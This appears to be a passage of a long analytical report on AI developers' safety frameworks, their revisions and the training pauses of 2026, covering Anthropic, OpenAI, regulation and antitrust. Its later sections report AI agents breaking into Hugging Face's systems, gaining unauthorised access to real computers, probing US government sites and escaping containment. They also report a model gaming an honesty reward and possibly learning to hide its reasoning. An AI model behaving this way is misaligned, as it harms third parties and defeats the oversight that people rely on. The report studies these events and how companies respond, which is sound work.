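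The announcement also assured customers that the policy would not change how they used Claude or "disrupt availability of our products". This did not contradict the promise to pause, because a company can stop training its next model and keep selling the current one. It did not cover future models, so a delay would have disappointed customers waiting for the next Claude without breaking the assurance.

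### A growing list of exceptions

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and found a few small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because nobody could yet predict a model's abilities well enough to set one. These changes are reasonable, but they set a pattern of Anthropic adjusting rules it had found hard to follow.

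A more important change was in a footnote. Version 2.0 broadened the emergency exception to cover ordinary competitors, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The footnote remains in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected much the same reasoning as a "race to the bottom".

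In version 2.1 of its safety framework, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. About two months later, it activated its level 3 protections for the first time. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that evaluators had found Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons.

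The main promise was still in place that May, when Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. If a model needed level 3 security that was not ready, Anthropic would pause training on any other model that was at least as capable. But it could first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, and it said harsher steps, such as withdrawing or deleting a model, "should rarely be necessary".

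The same document contains a mild promise not to slow progress. Anthropic wrote that matching protections to risks would keep people safe "without unnecessarily hindering progress". The word "unnecessarily" allows for necessary delays, so the sentence is consistent with the commitment to pause. It does show staff and readers which kind of safety measure the company hoped to use.

Anthropic could not rule out the danger with Claude Opus 4, so as a precaution it applied the level 3 protections, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In its account of the policy's successes and failures, Anthropic (2026) says it did this at reasonable cost. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its filters so hard to evade without something very like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. This is decent evidence that an if-then commitment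 can change what a company does, but it was an easier test because Anthropic could comply without stopping.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding protections for future models are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also drops the general promise not to train or release a model without adequate protections.

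Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

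Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. Futurism quotes him telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board unanimously approved the new policy.

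Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the further reason that if admitting a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping for years, everyone involved would feel pressure to find that it had not. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security by then without a pause or a comparable slowdown. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own. He expected that a company that stopped alone to raise the alarm would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

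He also wrote that the policymakers he had talked to cared enormously about which safety practices companies could follow without unduly slowing the industry's progress. He now hopes companies will adopt more and more precautions that do not slow them down, so that the law can later require those precautions of everyone.

Karnofsky's account is some of the most direct evidence that an expectation of no slowdown affects which safety measures survive. He had helped design a policy that included a pause. He concluded that measures that cause no delay had a much better chance of becoming law, and he shaped the next policy partly around that. But he says the expectation came from policymakers, and he does not say that companies or safety advocates had promised it to them. He also kept the slower measures in the document as recommendations, in case the politics changed.

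### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 has an appendix on competitors that contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
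- **Everyone else is careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor finds a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

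Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic gave roughly this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it is the one in which a delay would hurt the company most. In the earlier formula's terms, Anthropic has promised to delay mainly when D, the cost of delay, is low. The promises also apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies usually keep secret. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

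The two promises also do not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not automate research. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain that level of protection.

In April 2026, after readers raised questions, Anthropic added a clarification to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This is welcome, since a reader of version 3.0 might have thought that Anthropic had ruled such pauses out. But Anthropic could keep this promise by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it.

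Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated research, and with it the meaning of "highly capable". One route to the threshold is the doubling in the speed of AI progress described earlier. In Anthropic's example, progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 each year, so doubling the speed means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI's help, and AI keeps it at 9, then AI has doubled the speed compared with what would have happened otherwise. But the model has not crossed the threshold by this test, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway one. That may be right, but it means AI could account for half of AI progress before either promise to delay applied.

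### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been complaining that Anthropic was breaking what he took to be an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He says the employees disputed that promise and told him to hold the company to the policy instead, because the policy was an explicit commitment.

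Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, and that his own writing on them had mentioned escape clauses. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent, but his complaint was about what other employees had said. Karnofsky had seen few examples of who had promised what to whom, though he guessed there was some truth in the complaints. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is hardly neutral, but he conceded that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

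One reader warned early on, in a comment under the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the sentence about an implicit pause might be technically true but that people sometimes took it as a larger claim.

Habryka also argues that a commitment a company can change at any time is not a commitment. On this view, whether Anthropic paused always depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. This slightly overstates the case, because the board had to approve any change and Anthropic had to publish it. Critics would therefore see any weakening of the policy, though they had no power to prevent it.

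The change honestly corrected the written policy. Anthropic announced it, explained it at length and, by its own account, made it before reaching the higher levels. But Anthropic employees had told people that the company would stop, so the change also broke a promise to them. Some critics say that people made career decisions based on that promise. Anthropic would deserve more credit for candour if the original policy had made an exception for ordinary competition. It added that exception later, in a footnote, 16 months before announcing that competition had made the promise unworkable.

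Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had when it could not meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They think the last was best, and that using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the change gave up less than it seemed to.

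Williams and Freund also credit the new policy with making Anthropic publish more. Every three to six months, the company has to report on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These reports might help a government decide to order a pause. But Williams and Freund point out that a real pause would have been a much stronger warning than a document in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

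The criticism does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business. Less than four months later, the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. An earlier worked example assumed that a company would lose as much by breaking a pledge to stop as by breaking a promise about speed. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can lose little by abandoning a pledge to stop, at least if it rewrites the pledge before having to act on it.

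Anthropic's stated reasons did not include having promised anyone speed, and they fit competition and politics better. Still, the policy's history fits an uncomfortable reading of aspirational talk, in which a company keeps the parts of its promise that allow it to continue training and rewrites the part that would make it stop.

### Other companies' stopping clauses

Companies revise these documents often, so the dates in this table matter.

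| Framework | When the company would stop | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It does not release a model with a "High" dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", it needs safeguards during development as well. | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It releases a model that has reached a critical capability only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. |
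| Meta, February 2025 | It stops developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, if it cannot reduce the risk. | The model must add something that attackers could not get from existing tools. |
| xAI, August 2025 | It temporarily shuts down a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. | The clause is about systems in operation, not training runs. |

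OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to Anthropic's original promise. For a Critical ability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so keeping the model in-house is not enough to satisfy the rule. The framework also directed OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The clause about rivals in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly announce the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause anyway. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, which did not require Anthropic to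 stay safer than its rival, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, mentioned putting development or deployment on hold if a model neared a threshold before the protections were ready, though it also allowed the company to respond with additional tests. The later clause about other companies goes further than OpenAI's, because it applies if others have not adopted similar protections, even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

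The word "uniquely" in Meta's clause may introduce another dependence on rivals, even though the clause looks like the firmest of the four because it says that development will stop. If a competitor had already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model might no longer count as adding anything. That would be a sensible way to measure how much extra harm one model does, but it would also let several companies pass the same danger point, because each could be excused on the grounds that an earlier company had already passed it.

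In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework as its models approached or reached thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023.

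It looks suspicious when a company rewrites its stopping rules just as they start to apply, especially six months after Anthropic's change. But old rules can also be too weak or too vague, and OpenAI was tightening its monitoring at the time. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The key detail in a new version is whether OpenAI must still halt development when a model is rated Critical and safeguards are not ready, or must only consider halting.

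### Promises to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. The British and South Korean governments announced these commitments, but no law enforces them.

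Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which have no exception for a company whose rivals are advancing quickly. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that its policy helped to satisfy those commitments, but neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 mentions them. The omission does not prove that Anthropic has withdrawn from the agreement, and the company could still decide to stop, but it no longer has a published rule committing it to do so.

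The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.2, they agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (large-scale dangers) are acceptable. Otherwise, they have to reduce the risks first, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

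Anthropic dropped a promise to stop from its own policy while remaining party to a European code that contains a fairly similar one. This weakens Karnofsky's claim that nobody had come close to regulation that requires pausing under certain circumstances. He could answer that companies decide for themselves what "acceptable" means, so the code may never make anyone pause. Whether it does depends largely on whether European officials are willing to challenge a company's judgement. They can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a far greater penalty than the criticism Anthropic faced in February.

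California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to follow whatever framework they publish. It could therefore turn a voluntary promise to stop into a legal duty, but it could also discourage companies from making that promise. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. There are innocent reasons for separating the documents, such as keeping a safety policy short, but anyone who wants to know whether a company must stop has to find out which of them a court would enforce.

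### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, the group that Campos founded, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

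The scores for putting development on hold were low too. Four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. The researchers found that nearly every framework lacked clear thresholds for pausing development, which they counted among the most serious gaps.

The marks depend on what the researchers thought a good framework should contain, and Campos had been making similar criticisms since 2023. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that detailed advance promises can lead a company to do the wrong thing would give some of these frameworks higher marks for leaving them out. The study also assessed documents rather than behaviour, so a company with a low score might still stop when it should. It does show convincingly that vagueness about stopping was normal across the industry before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and that companies had mostly avoided making the promise Anthropic took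 back.

### What investors hear

If a company promises to stop training, its investors need to know how long it might go without a new product and whether it could pay its bills in the meantime. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but that promise is missing from versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy. The company could still keep such reserves without announcing them, but the public no longer has a statement to hold it to.

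In the October 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic warns that it may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. American companies have good reason to word such warnings carefully, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in an offering. They also have reason to mention even unlikely risks, so a warning is not a forecast. But this one has outside support, since Cotra thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

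The same warning would have been more serious a year earlier. Under version 2.2, a model that reached a similar threshold needed, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing it. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security in time without a pause, possibly for years, or something equally slow. Investors reading the filing alongside the old policy would have had to consider that Anthropic might soon stop training its best models, unless it had used its escape clause. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold leads to an outside review if Anthropic redacts much of its risk report. It leads to a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are demonstrably careful.

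## What AI companies did when safety called for delay

AI companies held models back for safety reasons before any of them had a safety framework. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to write fake news in bulk. It released the model in stages over the rest of the year, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The strategy came from a policy team led by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

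Anthropic also delayed releasing its first Claude model, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. In March 2023, it explained that it had begun releasing Claude because Claude's lead over the best public models had shrunk.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it had spent more than six months making the model safer, but some of that time also went into improving the product, so not all of the delay was for safety. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already using a version of the model in February 2023.

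### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its flagship model, GPT-4o, into one week before the model's launch that May. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* relays an anonymous source's complaint that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

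In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had months to examine GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources. A few days of automated tests may cover more than a few weeks of manual ones, but an ability that takes testers two months to find is unlikely to turn up in a few days. Nobody at OpenAI had to refuse a delay in either case, because OpenAI shortened the tests to fit the schedule. A list of announced pauses would miss this kind of decision.

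In July 2025, OpenAI publicly delayed a model that anyone would be able to download. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. Being unable to undo a mistake gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to wait. OpenAI released the model about three weeks later than planned.

### Anthropic's repairs in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several delays the company made before that summer's accidents. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic restarted from a version that had not yet learned these habits and changed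 the training tasks that had taught them.

By spring, Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide what they were thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its environments for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, such as broken tasks or tasks a model could cheat at, and put those back only after fixing them. Anthropic did not say how much training the freeze delayed.

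That month, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The most visible delay of the spring was to the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. About forty companies got access, according to techtrenches.dev, and an unauthorised group got in through a contractor on the day of the announcement. By June, the public could use a newer model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse.

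Anthropic took these steps without waiting for a public disaster, which is good evidence that a frontier company can slow down in response to its own tests. But it described the February and April steps in a post about its failures, when it had an incentive to mention earlier precautions. The post is more believable because it also admits mistakes, including that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left faulty environments in use.

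### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Other research and product work continued.

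OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early signs that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its safety framework required a halt at the Critical level, so this written rule may have contributed to the pause. Williams and Freund mention the incentive to deny reaching a threshold. OpenAI still admitted that it might have reached one, though it was already rewriting the framework.

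The new safeguards include ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule gives them practice at stopping, and they don't need to persuade the chief executive each time.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in its own framework, yet it released the model in early September, less than a month later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that people hailed Astra as a "generational leap". The framework may have worked as intended if the safeguards were ready by the release.

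That August, Anthropic came close to publicly promising that safety would not slow its progress. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some work because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

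Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, of "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models". Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring. The company had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

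The pause probably overlapped with the assurance that no pause was needed. The two are compatible because the assurance was about the models as a whole and the pause affected only part of their training. Still, anyone who heard only the assurance would have assumed that training was continuing as usual. The assurance did not prevent the delay, though it may have made the company slower to mention it.

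OpenAI paused training again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It later linked the pause to a separate incident, when an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates that incident to 20 September, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 2 September. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after OpenAI announced the pause.

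OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It did add some, including a ban on internet access during frontier training. But OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to restart, and three weeks after it did, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system that it had missed. These may have been minor, and no complex system is free of vulnerabilities.

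### Thirteen delays compared

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and it uses their own accounts of their reasons where they gave any. Other companies may have delayed work without announcing it, or may not have delayed any.

| Date | What the company delayed | How long | Trigger | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI: release of the full GPT-2 | Most of a year | Own judgement | Fear of misuse |
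| 2022–23 | Anthropic: release of the first Claude | About a year | Own judgement | Safety research came first |
| 2022–23 | OpenAI: release of GPT-4 | Over six months | Own testing | Making it safer |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: downloadable model | About three weeks | Own judgement | More tests before an irreversible step |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | Signs of cheating | Removing bad habits |
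| April 2026 | Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month | Faults found internally | Checks had fallen behind |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: most new product features | Mostly until early summer | Own judgement | Security had fallen behind |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: public release of Mythos Preview | No set end | Own testing | Hacking ability |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | Incident and written threshold | Stronger monitoring and security |
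| July–August 2026 | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Incidents | Real-time monitoring |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Less than a week after the announcement | Incident | Additional safeguards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Own judgement | Security and alignment |
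| November 2026 | Anthropic: use of new models in capabilities research | 14 days per model, as a trial | Own judgement | First step towards a speed limit |

Outside pressure doesn't appear as the main trigger of any of these delays, though it may have contributed to several. The government's June ban on two Anthropic models is the clearest example of outside pressure, but it is not in the table because safety may not have been the reason for the ban.

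### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

Anthropic delayed pre-training from November to January and says it may extend the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) before training the next generation.

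Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks that delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was comparing his company with its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when AI becomes dangerous.

Delaying pre-training by six weeks can set progress back by much less than six weeks if research continues. Researchers can keep inventing better training methods with the models they already have, then use those methods when the run begins. They lose only six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, they lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is invented for illustration, and Lifland's own model is much more detailed.

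The loss would be larger if the new model were much more useful than the old one, or if the researchers could learn little without a large training run. It would also be larger if the company left its chips idle for six weeks instead of using them for something else. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation and was moving the chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's statement that the run had been due in November counts against this, but outsiders cannot check the original schedule.

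A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and directly reduces the help that researchers get from AI. Lifland therefore estimates that even a 14-day wait would cause a delay of weeks if a company kept it up while AI took over AI research, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of months. Those estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company that applied it only to major new models would slow down less.

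*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day period as an experiment covering each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic presumably decides which models qualify. Lifland still likes the experiment because it lets the company practise a technique it may later need to use for longer.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. The rise may have had other causes, since the shares had been recovering from a fall the week before, but it still suggests that announcing a modest delay is not ruinous. Investors may have realised that six weeks would cost the company very little, so they might react quite differently to a delay of a year.

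### Staff who doubt that the models can be released

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies, in which some thought the problem was fixable while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

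An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The Anthropic spokesperson also pointed to delays in pre-training.

The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. Their fears still matter, because these employees may know of unpublished test results. If they are right, safety already calls for a much longer delay than any company has announced.

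OpenAI's answer is about delaying releases, which a company can do while its capabilities grow as fast as before. Anthropic recognises this danger in its answer, but "may slow down" does not commit the company to any specific action.

### Could companies agree to stop together?

Anthropic has said that it would pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why American antitrust law might forbid developers from agreeing to pause.

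Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing the justification, including agreements to limit output. If AI companies agreed to pause, they would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat them like a cartel of oil producers agreeing to pump less.

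A court might hear the justification and still reject it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept a pause prompted by a dangerous test result, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

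The risk depends on the form of the pause:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** The auditor tests the models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.
- **The companies sign a formal agreement with each other.** This carries the highest risk. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make the pause reliable would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

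Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which were already reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would tolerate a pause. A law requiring companies to stop at certain thresholds would be cleaner, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considered such a law unlikely in the near term.

Competition law therefore gives companies a reason not to promise each other a pause, but it does not explain why any company should keep its own pauses short. Every delay in the table was one company's decision, and OpenAI and Anthropic could each have waited longer without breaking the Sherman Act. Competition law matters most for a delay so long that no company would accept it alone.

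### Delay before and after an accident

The 2026 pauses show that companies committed to speed can stop, which refutes the strongest form of the worry about no-slowdown promises. OpenAI had been among the most vocal advocates of faster AI, and it interrupted training twice in three months.

But a weaker version of the worry predicts much the same thing. As the earlier worked example showed, a promise about speed changes a company's decision only when the evidence is moderately worrying. An accident is usually more alarming than that, so the company pauses whether or not it made the promise. Apart from Anthropic's repairs that spring, every interruption in the table to training already under way followed an incident.

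Roon, a popular commentator on AI whom Nolan quotes, asked companies to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Woods's account of safety between accidents gives both reason for concern. If people are more willing to stop just after a failure, the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of what the same companies will do after a year without failures.

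Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against this weaker version. The company postponed a major training run without having had an accident of its own, and its share price rose. But the delay came after a summer of accidents across the industry, when much of the public and many employees wanted caution. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, so the delay may have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it would have the year before.

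Competition explains the longer record better than promises do. OpenAI spent over six months on GPT-4 when it had few close rivals, and by 2025 it was reportedly allowing days for tests. Anthropic released its first Claude when other companies had nearly caught up. A promise could have contributed to either decision, but both can be explained without one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of future pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

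Comparing the two companies is also inconclusive. Anthropic's leaders have talked more openly about the tradeoffs of safety than OpenAI's, and in 2026 Anthropic delayed work more often than OpenAI without being forced to by an accident. We would expect this if promises of speed discourage delay, but greater worry about AI may lead people both to promise less speed and to stop more often. Anthropic also published an unusually detailed list of small internal delays, and OpenAI may have made similar ones without reporting them. And in August, OpenAI announced a pause while Anthropic insisted that none was necessary.

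Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. A pause might reassure investors who feared another accident or worry those who wanted faster growth, so it is hard to say whether the planned sales made the companies more or less willing to pause. Freedman thought that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and at other times is forced to act in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

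No one in any of these cases is known to have argued at a meeting against a delay because the company had promised there would be none. Such an argument would be more direct evidence of the promises' effect. The people who most clearly ruled out a pause were government officials, and they gave a different reason. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Later that month, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI had already stopped its training by then, and neither man tried to make it start again.

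## Evidence from spaceflight, aviation, drug approval and industrial work

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe a new piece of flight software. They wrote in the minutes that if they stressed that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing was already under contract to pay for that kind of impact. This is close to opposing a safety step because it would break a promise about speed, which no one at an AI company is known to have done at a meeting.

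### The 737 MAX and the flight simulator

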